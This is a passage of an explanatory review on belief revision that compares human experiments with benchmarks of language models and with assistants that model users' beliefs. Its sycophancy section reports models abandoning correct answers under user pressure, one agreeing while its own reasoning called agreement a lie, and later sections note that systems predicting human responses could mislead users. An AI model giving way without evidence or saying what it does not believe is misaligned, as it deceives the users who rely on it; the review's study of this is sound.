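| Success | Doubting a newcomer's advice about a route you know well | Marking a statement as uncertain after accepting that it is true |
| Recovery | Not concluding that Cleopatra had a son | Finding your key and still doubting what you had inferred from having it |
| Preservation | No longer expecting the parcel on time | Accepting "p if and only if q" and then p, but not concluding q |
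| Extensionality | Reacting to a hint in the wording | Reacting differently to two wordings that you know mean the same |
| Consistency | Believing of each lottery ticket that it will lose, and that one will win | Relying on an accusation that you accept is false |

The students in Ecker and Antonio's study of continued influence seem to have made the last error in the table. There is little evidence on extensionality, but none of the examples above gives a reason to reject the postulate.

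People seem to break Preservation with good reason more often than any other postulate, and the students who stopped believing that the washing powder worked may be an example. Suppose the powder removes either 95% or 20% of stains. A stain that stays is then 16 times as likely with the bad powder as with the good one. One such stain should lower a person's confidence that the powder is good from 90% to 36%, or from 99% to 86%. So the students who relied on a salesman's word may have been right to change their minds after one stain, while those who relied on their own past use had more reason to keep their belief.

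## Tests of belief revision in language models

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text. Researchers can give a model a rule, a fact and some new information, then ask what follows, much as Elio and Pelletier did with students. They have to decide what a model's beliefs are before they can call a changed answer a revised belief.

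### Where a model's beliefs come from

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) look at whether a model endorses a sentence, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. They leave open what happens inside the model.

By that standard, some of a model's beliefs come from the conversation. If you tell it that a job candidate has priority, it will use that in later answers. It works out each answer from the whole text of the conversation, including statements you have since taken back, and has no list of beliefs from which it could delete an entry. Other beliefs come from its weights, the numbers that its makers adjust during training. Because of its weights, a model can name the capital of Spain when nobody has mentioned it. An ordinary conversation doesn't change them.

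Model editing means changing a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), by Peter Hase and colleagues, treats this as belief revision. If an edit makes a model say that a singer was born in Lyon instead of Geneva, logic doesn't settle whether the model should also say that she is French or that her parents had moved, just as it didn't settle the case of the sugary drink. Hase and colleagues also doubt that models always have beliefs to edit, and see problems with adjusting how strongly a model holds them. To get a definite standard, they trained models from scratch on facts from the public database Wikidata and compared them with a Bayesian reasoner. The AGM postulates allow too many different revisions to serve as that standard.

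A model's answers within a conversation are sometimes too unstable to look like beliefs. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) asked three small models, whose weights anyone can download, each question three times. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B chose the same answer all three times in about 98% of cases, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 49%.

Rewording a question can also change the answer. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) rewrote questions in logically equivalent ways, such as with a double negation. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but scored 60.3% on consistency across the versions. This problem is more basic than a failure of extensionality, because an AGM agent would give equivalent questions the same answer even before receiving new information.

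### Withdrawing a reason but not the conclusion

*Belief Revision* (2024), by Bryan Wilie and colleagues, introduced an early set of test questions called Belief-R, based on Byrne's experiments about Mary and the play. A model draws a conclusion, reads another premise, and then has to keep the conclusion or give it up. According to Sokol and colleagues, even large models of the time performed near chance, changing some answers too readily and failing to change others. But Belief-R expects a model to stop concluding that Mary will go to the play after it reads the sentence about money, so a model that took every sentence literally and obeyed preservation would have lost marks.

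Belief-R only adds premises. *ReviseQA*, a 2025 benchmark by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, also removes premises over several turns of a conversation, but only where the removal changes the right answer. *DeltaLogic*, from 2026, makes minimal edits to a set of premises, and when it removes a supporting premise, the right answer is always "unknown". A model could therefore do well on the removals in either test by abandoning its answer every time.

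*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) added a case missing from earlier tests, in which a conclusion loses one reason but still has another. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The next message withdraws "B has priority", and the model has to choose again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the correct answer would now be A.

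All ten models chose correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Guessing among the three candidates would be right 33% of the time.

The 93.1% is probably less impressive than it looks. When the models wrote out their reasoning, some seem to have excluded the candidate who lost priority and compared only the other two. This shortcut always gives the right answer when the choice should change, because the right choice is then the better of the other two, and always gives the wrong answer when the choice should stay the same.

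The case that the models failed is logically the safer one. Withdrawing "B has priority" doesn't establish that B lacks priority. If B has the highest score, B wins whether or not it has priority, as long as nobody else does. Choosing A when A has the highest score also requires assuming that nobody has priority unless someone says so.

Repeating a question right after a withdrawal might also hint that the answer has changed, much as people took the remark about Mary's money as a hint. Park and colleagues tested this indirectly with five of the models. Telling the models not to assume the earlier answer was right or wrong raised their accuracy on the unchanged answers by 9.4 percentage points. But telling them just to be careful and accurate raised it by 7.0 points, so the hint can explain only a small part of the problem.

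The other three tasks adapted existing question sets. In bAbI, the model reports where somebody is, based on a list of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from some premises. The table gives average accuracy for the ten models, with and without a short chain of reasoning before the answer.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasoning |
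|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 47% | 75% | 93% | 92% |
| bAbI | 76% | 65% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| FOLIO | 63% | 31% | 54% | 81% | 81% |
| ProofWriter | 53% | 29% | 41% | 42% | 58% |

Reasoning helped most where the answer should stay the same, but even then the models got a quarter of the simple candidate questions wrong.

In FOLIO, the right answer was always "true" or "false" before the withdrawal, and it became "unknown" whenever it changed. The models did better on those changed questions than on the original ones, which suggests that a withdrawal pushed them towards "unknown" whether or not it affected the right answer. In bAbI, the models showed the opposite bias when they answered directly, making more errors where the answer should change than where it should stay the same. The FOLIO test questions also came from only 24 original cases, which the researchers varied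 by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, worked much better than instructions. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on unchanged answers in the candidate task from 17.1% to 99.8%. The five models that Park and colleagues trained gained an average of 32 to 53 points on unchanged answers, depending on which of the four tasks was tested. But when they trained models on the candidate task alone, the average gains on the other tasks were only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. After a withdrawal in the candidate task, the right answer is always the candidate with the highest score. A model can learn that shortcut without learning to check which evidence still supports a conclusion.

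All ten models were open-weight and modest in size, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Size alone doesn't explain the failures, since Llama-3.1-8B began at 91.1% on unchanged answers in the candidate task, far above the larger Qwen3-14B. Nobody seems to have published results on this kind of test for the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Strong models now usually reason before they answer, so the figures with reasoning are the better guide to how they might score, though even those figures may well be too low.

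Park and colleagues count as right the answers that Hansson's belief bases and Doyle's truth maintenance systems would give. Under both, an agent drops the withdrawn statement, keeps the scores and the rule, and works out the conclusion again. An agent that forgot the scores along with the priority could still satisfy the AGM postulates for contraction, so a model that fails this test doesn't necessarily violate AGM.

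### A direct test of the postulates

*AGM-Bench* appears to be the only benchmark built on the AGM postulates themselves. Its 2,400 artificial scenarios test six postulates for a single revision and Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. The researchers ran it on seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. All seven usually satisfied success and consistency, meaning they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. They systematically violated inclusion and a requirement that unrelated beliefs stay unchanged.

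*AGM-Bench* uses "preservation" to mean keeping unrelated beliefs, and tests the postulate usually called preservation under its other name, vacuity. Belief bases protect unrelated beliefs but the AGM postulates don't, so failing to keep them counts against the models only by the standard of belief bases.

Violations of inclusion are more serious, because inclusion is one of the AGM postulates. Even so, the researchers know only the beliefs they wrote into a scenario. A model that also draws on what it learned in training may reach a sensible conclusion that seems to have no basis in the scenario. Elio's students likewise used knowledge beyond the premises when they thought of reasons why a cut finger might not bleed.

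Under repeated revision, the models sometimes kept information that the scenario had retracted and sometimes dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Models trained to reason did better than standard chat models on a single revision, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated.

### Giving way to a user

A model can also change its answer when a user pushes back without offering evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an earlier study of ten models on seven tasks found that asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of their answers.

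The strongest current models resist a single challenge much better. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models students' correct solutions to engineering problems, with each student insisting that the solution was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution in 98.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. Some of the remaining failures may not be sycophancy, since a model that can't solve a problem can't be sure that the student did. Claude Fable 5.1 solved only 86.0% of the problems by itself.

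Longer arguments are harder for models to withstand. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had one model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time and relying on fallacies and plain insistence. Each tested model had 200 of these conversations, half starting from a factual mistake and half from a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's claim as its own view.

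| Model | Factual mistake, 5 turns | Factual mistake, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

(The figures for factual mistakes include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have stronger models than those in the table.)

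Some of these collapses may not be changes of belief. Certain models write out their reasoning before they reply, and in the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, that reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In one conversation, the user insisted that stoplights detect cars by weight, when they actually detect metal. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed at the twelfth turn, although it had just described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning. If we go by what the model endorses to the user, its belief changed. If we go by its reasoning, only its answer changed, like that of a person who says "fine, you're right" to end a quarrel. AGM theory covers changes of belief, so it doesn't apply when only the answer changes.

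The theory also doesn't explain why giving way to the user is a mistake. The success postulate requires accepting new information, so the model should accept the claim about stoplights at the first turn, unless the new information is only that the user made the claim.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in more ordinary conversations, in which a simulated user sent five messages and another model judged the replies. The overall failure rate ran from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 and 27.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it includes faults such as undeserved praise. The rule closest to belief revision is that a model shouldn't abandon a supported position without new reasons. On average, the models broke it in 33% of conversations. That rate is probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote each scenario twice and preferred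 the version on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed.

An instruction to put accuracy first reduced that 33% to 5%, and GPT-6 Astra's overall failure rate to 3.1%. The tendency to give way is therefore easy to change, at least in these conversations. However, the instruction also made most models more likely to ignore or dismiss what users had said about their feelings.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, every model always updated when a user produced real evidence. In their main example, the user is a manager who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and then produces a message in which the colleague admits it. Because this evidence supports the manager's suspicion, a model that merely agreed with the manager would also pass.

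To separate the two influences, Guo and Cui took 36 scenarios and independently varied whether the model received a relevant new fact and whether somebody with a stake in the matter pressed for a particular conclusion. They measured movement towards the favoured conclusion on a scale from −1 to 1. When Qwen3-8B had to support a claim, oppose it or say it was uncertain, evidence moved it by 0.35 and pressure by 0.12. When it had to recommend an action in the same scenarios, evidence moved it by −0.04, which could be chance, and pressure by 0.18. So whether evidence or pressure moved the model more depended on the kind of answer it had to give.

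Instructions to resist pressure had a mixed effect on the small models in this study. Gemma-3-12B's probability estimates moved less in the requested direction on balance, but they moved more in total because some now shifted the opposite way. Shifting an estimate in either direction because of pressure is a failure to follow the evidence.

### Beliefs that should be hard to move

A further question about entrenchment is whether models protect any beliefs when everything else is up for discussion. Sokol and colleagues chose five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They argued against each without offering evidence, by appealing to friendship, claiming that a model only repeats its training data and so can't be certain of anything, or pressing the model to be consistent with what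 it had already conceded.

All eight models from autumn 2025 eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight models from February 2026, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted the appeals to friendship, but the sceptical arguments eventually worked.

Sokol and colleagues used a generous standard for giving way, though. They counted a model as giving way if it did so in even one of five attempts, and they counted suspending judgement as well as agreeing. GPT-4o, for example, called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was fake, but did not assert that it was. A philosophy student who suspends judgement about the Moon landing after a sceptical argument may still act as if it happened. So the study shows that these beliefs can be dislodged, but not how often.

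Once a model had conceded that it couldn't check its own reasoning, and then that it therefore couldn't reject any claim, its concessions contradicted its belief that 2 + 2 = 4. An agent with a sensible entrenchment ordering would take back the recent concession, but the models kept it and gave up the arithmetic. Even those that resisted for longer tended to hold out only while they had a reply to the latest argument. None kept the belief while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument.

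### People and models on the same problems

No published study seems to have given people and models the same belief revision problems. The closest comparisons test reasoning that involves no revision. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday causal problem could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the same kind of conditional sentence was harder for both people and models. The models did much worse than people on questions that depended on what a speaker implies, but not on the control questions.

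Johnson and Seifert's readers went on using the withdrawn report about paint and gas, while Park and colleagues' models abandoned a candidate who still had the highest score. The tasks differ too much to conclude from this that people keep too many of their beliefs after a retraction and models too few. The readers had to remember a story and explain a fire, and the paint was a good explanation with no obvious replacement. The models had the full text in their input, and the question had one right answer that took a single comparison to find.

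A closer human parallel comes from the diet experiments, where some people decided the rule about weight was wrong and then also doubted the diet's effect on iron. But a single cause could spoil both effects of a diet, whereas losing priority doesn't affect a candidate's score. Most adults would probably pick B again, but nobody seems to have tested this.

It is also hard to compare people with models under pressure. Most of Mercier and Van der Henst's students refused the newcomer's advice about the route, but they heard it only once, and a newcomer's advice is at least some evidence. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Sokol and colleagues tested their arguments on people. After 25 rounds with someone who never concedes a point, a person might well say whatever ended the conversation, or leave, which the models could not do.

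## Systems that track what a user believes

*HabitusMem* (2026) proposes that an assistant store beliefs about the user instead of excerpts from past conversations, and revise them as evidence arrives. In its example, a user who has turned down the same brand of wine several times asks the assistant to order a bottle without naming a brand. The assistant should update the delivery address when the user moves house, but a gift for a friend should barely change its beliefs about the user's own taste. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) describes several other memory systems, including some that add, update and delete entries and one that attaches probabilities to competing beliefs.

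These systems mostly track preferences. A tutoring or planning system also needs to track what the user thinks is true, because it can't correct a misunderstanding it hasn't detected.

People rarely mention every belief they have changed, so a system that tells a user something new has to predict how the user's beliefs will change. If a user reasons badly, an accurate user model has to include the bad reasoning.

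### A wrong prediction

Nora manages a small team. She believes that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and that Alice and Ben are both worried. Her planning assistant has recorded these beliefs, and it now tells her that Alice has been concentrating well all week.

The assistant predicts that Nora will change her beliefs as little as possible, and it counts giving up a general rule as a bigger change than giving up a fact about one person. So it records that Nora no longer thinks Alice is worried. In fact, Nora has stopped believing the rule. The next day, the assistant postpones Ben's proofreading and explains that Ben is worried. Nora agrees that he is, but she no longer thinks that is a reason to postpone the proofreading.

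| How Nora revised | Is Alice worried? | Will Ben struggle? | Does "Ben is worried" work as an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up the fact, as the assistant predicted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gave up the rule | Yes | No particular reason to think so | No |
| Added an exception to the rule | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The last row may be the most common, since Elio found that people usually amend the rules they say they disbelieve. If Nora decides that Alice has a good way of coping, she will still expect Ben to struggle unless he has one too. The assistant's explanation then works, even though its record about Alice is wrong. An assistant that assumed people drop rules outright would make the different mistake of arguing for something Nora already believes.

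A system can also predict the direction of a belief change correctly but get its size wrong. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who saw an AI succeed and fail changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about 52% as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, then sees failures that should lower that estimate to 60%. The user will probably end up near 70%. A system that assumed Bayes' rule would underestimate how much the user still relied on the AI.

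### Explaining a plan by correcting the user

Subbarao Kambhampati, Sarath Sreedharan, Tathagata Chakraborti and their colleagues at Arizona State University use a model of the user to work out what needs explaining. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, and does both with a single "tuck" action. An operator who doesn't know Fetch has to do this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so the tuck in its actual plan looks like a wasted step.

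Their method, model reconciliation, searches for the fewest corrections to the operator's model that would make the robot's plan the best one available. If π is the plan and M is the operator's model after the corrections, the condition is

C(π, M) = C*(M)

where C(π, M) is the plan's cost according to M and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan according to M. Each correction has to match the robot's own model, so the robot can't justify itself with something it believes to be false. For Fetch, a single correction is enough: moving requires a tucked arm.

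An explanation like this can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose the operator later learns that the robot also has to crouch before it moves. She doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, so she expects a separate crouch, and the robot's plan looks wrong to her again even though everything she has learned is true. A longer explanation avoids this by telling her both that moving requires a crouch and that tucking produces one. The plan then makes sense whatever else she learns about the robot.

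The search can be slow. In block-stacking problems, finding the shortest explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the two models differed in three places. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system knows the user's model and that the user plans as well as the system does. Their revision rule has the user accept every correction and change nothing else. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a later method that relaxes the first assumption by finding explanations that suit several possible user models.

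In a follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), 27 people played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot whose map of a damaged building might differ from theirs. They had to judge whether the robot's route was the best, and could give up a few points for corrections to their map. Most who asked for corrections then judged the route correctly.

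Another 22 people explained routes to a teammate by correcting the teammate's map. Most of those given no restrictions marked every difference. When asked to give as little information as possible, most participants gave the kind of minimal explanation that the algorithm produces. Some explanations of completed routes left out corrections that the teammate could infer. For example, anyone who sees a robot drive through a corridor marked as blocked will realise that the rubble has gone.

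These results support the method for beliefs that don't depend on one another. Rubble in one corridor implies nothing about the next, so the participants had no general rule to give up. The method's revision rule is more doubtful for beliefs like Nora's, where one correction can change what she expects of other people.

### A revision operator built around explanations

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, propose a revision operator (a function that turns old beliefs and new information into new beliefs) for user models. They represent the user's beliefs as a set of facts and rules, and new information as an explanation of some fact. The explanation must be consistent, imply that fact and contain nothing unnecessary.

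In one example, a user believes that Charlie and Diana are worried and that worried people have insomnia. She then learns that Charlie doesn't have insomnia. The explanation is that he is worried but has a coping strategy, and worried people with a coping strategy don't have insomnia.

1. Add E to B, which here produces a contradiction.
2. Find all the sets of beliefs whose removal would restore consistency.
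3. Pick one that leaves φ still implied, and remove it.

The user can't resolve this by deciding that Charlie isn't worried, because the explanation of his good sleep depends on his being worried. She has to give up the rule, at least for Charlie, and may keep it or drop it for Diana. Vasileiou and Yeoh measure a revision by taking all the particular facts held before or after it and finding the share held at only one of those times. Keeping the rule for Diana gives 3 out of 6, and dropping it gives 4 out of 6.

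The operator doesn't choose the explanation, so somebody has to supply it, and that explanation largely determines the outcome. If the explanation had been that Charlie had stopped worrying and that people without worries sleep well, the user would have had to give up the fact but could have kept the rule.

The operator also doesn't determine which set to remove in the third step. Vasileiou and Yeoh leave that to future work, because it depends on the user's existing beliefs, scepticism and openness. The operator permits the smallest possible revision, a much larger one, and even one in which the user also stops believing that Paris is in France. So Nora's assistant can't use it to determine whether she has stopped expecting Ben to struggle.

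| Condition | Does the operator satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Success | Yes, for the fact being explained |
| Consistency | Yes |
| Inclusion | Yes, if the explanation counts as part of the new information |
| Preservation | Yes, if the explanation contradicts nothing in the base |
| Extensionality | Not necessarily, since the result can depend on the explanation and its wording |
| Hansson's limit on which beliefs an agent may drop | No |

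Because the operator keeps success, the user can never reject the news. An earlier operator, which Marcelo Falappa, Gabriele Kern-Isberner and Guillermo Simari published in 2002, also revises by explanations but allows the user to reject them, which seems a better fit for people who hear something from a salesman. The later operator also keeps preservation, so it can't describe the students who lost faith in a washing powder after one stain.

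Vasileiou and Yeoh offer a proof that four conditions characterise the operator exactly: inclusion, consistency, acceptance of the explained fact, and a requirement that explanations that conflict with the base in the same ways lead to the same removals. The list needs a fifth condition, preservation, because an agent could satisfy the other four and still drop a belief that nothing had contradicted, which the operator never does.

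The paper reports no computational tests, such as a comparison between the operator's predictions and people's answers. Its evidence comes from two experiments. The first has the same 62 participants and the same counts (416 of 499) as the first experiment that Vasileiou and colleagues published in 2025. The second resembles its 2025 counterpart and had the same number of participants, but the counts differ. In the 2024 paper, 289 of 313 answers (92%) were classified as non-minimal, compared with 282 of 318 (89%) for the same two kinds of problem in the 2025 paper. It is unclear whether the difference comes from new participants or from reclassified answers, so it would be a mistake to add the two counts together.

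More data of this kind wouldn't help much, because the operator allows nearly every answer that people gave. The operator needs a rule for the third step whose predictions could be wrong.

### Learning how a particular user revises

Another approach is to fit the revision rule to each user. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) describes Persona, a system that assigns a probability to each situation the user might believe to be the case. When somebody makes an argument in which the user has confidence p, Persona rescales the probabilities of the situations in which the argument holds so that they add up to p, and the rest so that they add up to 1 − p. Suppose there are eight equally likely situations and the argument holds in two. If p is 0.67, the probability of each of those two rises from 0.125 to 0.335, and that of each of the other six falls to 0.055.

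Persona lets a user be half convinced by a claim, so it doesn't follow the success postulate, which requires people to accept new information. When it updates, it doesn't change how it ranks the situations where the claim is true relative to each other, or those where the claim is false, as Darwiche and Pearl's postulates require. It also adjusts for people's tendency to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, using two numbers that it fits to each person.

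Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh tested Persona on 184 people, each of whom argued with an AI assistant for up to five rounds about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue. Persona approximated their beliefs better than earlier methods built for this kind of dialogue. The study didn't measure whether using Persona would make an assistant more helpful.

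### Following a user over many conversations

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested whether language models can track users' changing views. Its benchmark has 2,400 simulated users, each with 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values or products. Between conversations, a user's view may stay the same, change because of new evidence, or contradict what the user said earlier. In some conversations, the user gets no new evidence, but the context could mislead a model into inferring that the view has changed. After each conversation, annotators scored the user's views from −1 to 1, and the models had to estimate those scores.

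In the table, tracking accuracy is 1 if a model perfectly estimates the user's view after new evidence changes it, and 0 if the error is as large as the change. Models received either the current conversation alone or the current conversation plus five relevant earlier ones. The last two columns show results with the earlier conversations.

| Model | Tracking, current conversation only | Tracking, with earlier ones | Contradictions handled | Drift resistance |
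|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Access to earlier conversations improved tracking for every model, by 0.09 on average. All three models with a published breakdown by topic tracked political views least well. The models all date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

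Myakala and colleagues conclude that models which follow real changes well are bad at resisting drift, meaning changes without evidence. The table doesn't support this. GPT-4o fits the description, but among the other six models, those that followed real changes better generally resisted drift better too.

The drift score is also faulty. It compares the direction a model's estimate moved with the direction the user's view moved, and subtracts the similarity from 1. If the user's view didn't move, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model did. If the view moved a little, a model that correctly followed it loses points. And because the conversations were written in advance, no model could influence a user, so the scores aren't evidence that models push people towards new opinions.

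*BeliefShift* mainly tests whether a model can recognize a simulated user's new view from evidence in the conversation. It doesn't test whether a model could predict that someone like Nora, told only about Alice, would change her mind about Ben. A language model generated 60% of the users' histories, so their changes of mind may not resemble those of real people.

### Does a better prediction help anyone?

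No published study appears to have tested whether people work better with a system that predicts their belief revisions in a human-like way. The closest is probably an experiment in *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020). Twelve people had to find their way around a simulated grid, and could tell where they were only from messages that named an object in front of them. Their maps deliberately left out some objects.

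One assistant assumed that users would learn from a message whatever it would have learned itself. It often named objects that stood in only one place, including some that were missing from the users' maps. A second assistant had learned from the users' earlier moves that they ignored the missing objects, so it named only landmarks they knew. Users got closer to their goal faster with the second assistant.

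Participants always used that assistant last, so practice may have helped, although performance improved sharply as soon as it was introduced. The reported significance test compares it with no assistance, not with the first assistant. The experimenters had also created the gap in people's knowledge, and nobody had to choose between a rule and a fact.

In another of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, people landed a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned that they underestimated how far the craft was tilting, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator, and they kept the craft more level. The false reading made their beliefs about the tilt more accurate, but a system that can predict how people respond to false information could also mislead them. Chakraborti and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method, since a planner could deceive the user if its corrections no longer had to match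 its own model.

A direct test would give people the same task with one of three assistants. The first would predict that users keep their general rules, the second would predict that they revise their beliefs to fit an explanation, and the third would ask, "Do you still think worried people find it hard to concentrate?" Predicting may not work better than asking when a question takes five seconds. Better predictions should matter more when the user is too busy to answer, like a rescue commander directing several teams.

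## Whether an AI should revise its own beliefs as people do

Nora's assistant went wrong because it didn't predict that she would give up the rule about worried people. To avoid this, an assistant needs to predict how people like Nora revise their beliefs, but it doesn't need to revise its own beliefs the same way. It could record that Nora no longer thinks worry affects concentration and still believe that it does.

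Writers often don't distinguish these two claims. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) needs only the first, because it concerns AI agents that play people in simulations. Vasileiou and colleagues recommend explanation-based revision both for systems that model human reasoning and for systems that only interact with people. Vasileiou and Yeoh also see a growing need to align AI processes with human cognition, although they designed their operator for user models and don't want it to replace existing operators.

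### The argument from understanding

The argument for the second claim has three premises:

1. People must be able to follow and check an AI's reasoning.
2. People follow reasoning best when it resembles their own.
3. People revise their beliefs by explaining what went wrong.

If all three are true, it seems an AI should revise its beliefs by explanation too. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the fullest recent defence of the first two, though they write about decisions in general. They accept that few people care how an AI forecasts the weather, but they think some people will let an AI act for them in serious matters, such as choosing which dying patient gets a kidney, only if it reasons as they would.

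The first premise combines the ability to follow an argument with the ability to notice when it is wrong, and people can have the first without the second. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned money for judging them correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers.

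| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Reading an argument for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Palod and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that only the arguments for and against really improved people's judgement, since people who read the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%). People who read both sides accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, the six-point difference could be chance.

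Other studies also found that people follow reasoning without checking it well. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people had a crucial fact that they knew the AI lacked, but they still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (about 81%, compared with 77.3%). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that an explanation's coherence was a good guide to whether the AI was right, but that people chose explanations by surface features such as quotations. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people find missing steps the hardest errors to spot. The story about the viper and the antidote omits such a step, the evidence for the antidote.

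Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether people understand an explanation better when it uses familiar reasoning. They cite a study in which dermatologists trusted an AI more when its reasons for a diagnosis overlapped with their own. But this is evidence about trust, not understanding, and a doctor who trusts an AI because its reasoning resembles hers may overlook mistakes they both make.

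They also surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary AI systems, all equally accurate. One couldn't explain its decisions, one gave accurate explanations that felt foreign, and one reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". Most people preferred the third in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. However, "thoughtful" and "informed" are praise, so some people may have chosen the third system for those qualities rather than for reasoning like a person. The survey also assumed equal accuracy, but an AI that copied people's mistakes might be less accurate.

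In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested understanding more directly. They showed each of 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning for questions about which events overlapped in time. People found the reasoning from an algorithm that picked out the relevant facts in a passage easiest to follow, rating it 4.84 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for DeepSeek R1's long reasoning. Short, correct steps may therefore matter more than a resemblance to human thought, although the study didn't measure resemblance.

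The third premise is only partly true. People readily explain contradictions, but in most of the experiments the researchers had asked for an explanation or supplied one. Even if we knew exactly how people revise their beliefs, we would still have to decide which of their habits an AI should copy. Keswani and colleagues want an AI to reason as its user would with enough time and information. They think that if a hiring manager says she values varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities, the AI should follow the reasoning she endorses.

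By that standard, an AI shouldn't copy the students who relied on an accusation after accepting that it was false, since few of them would defend doing so. Whether it should copy people who give up the rule and keep the fact depends on whether they would still do so after reflection, and the experiments mostly recorded first answers. The best version of the argument therefore supports an improved form of human reasoning, and we need a standard from outside the experiments to decide what counts as an improvement.

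### The case for a formal standard

Almeida and Casals recommend AGM theory as a foundation for AI agents, which constantly receive conflicting information from sensors, users and other agents. They think the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into working systems. On Camargo's strict view, an AI that broke the postulates because people do would be irrational.

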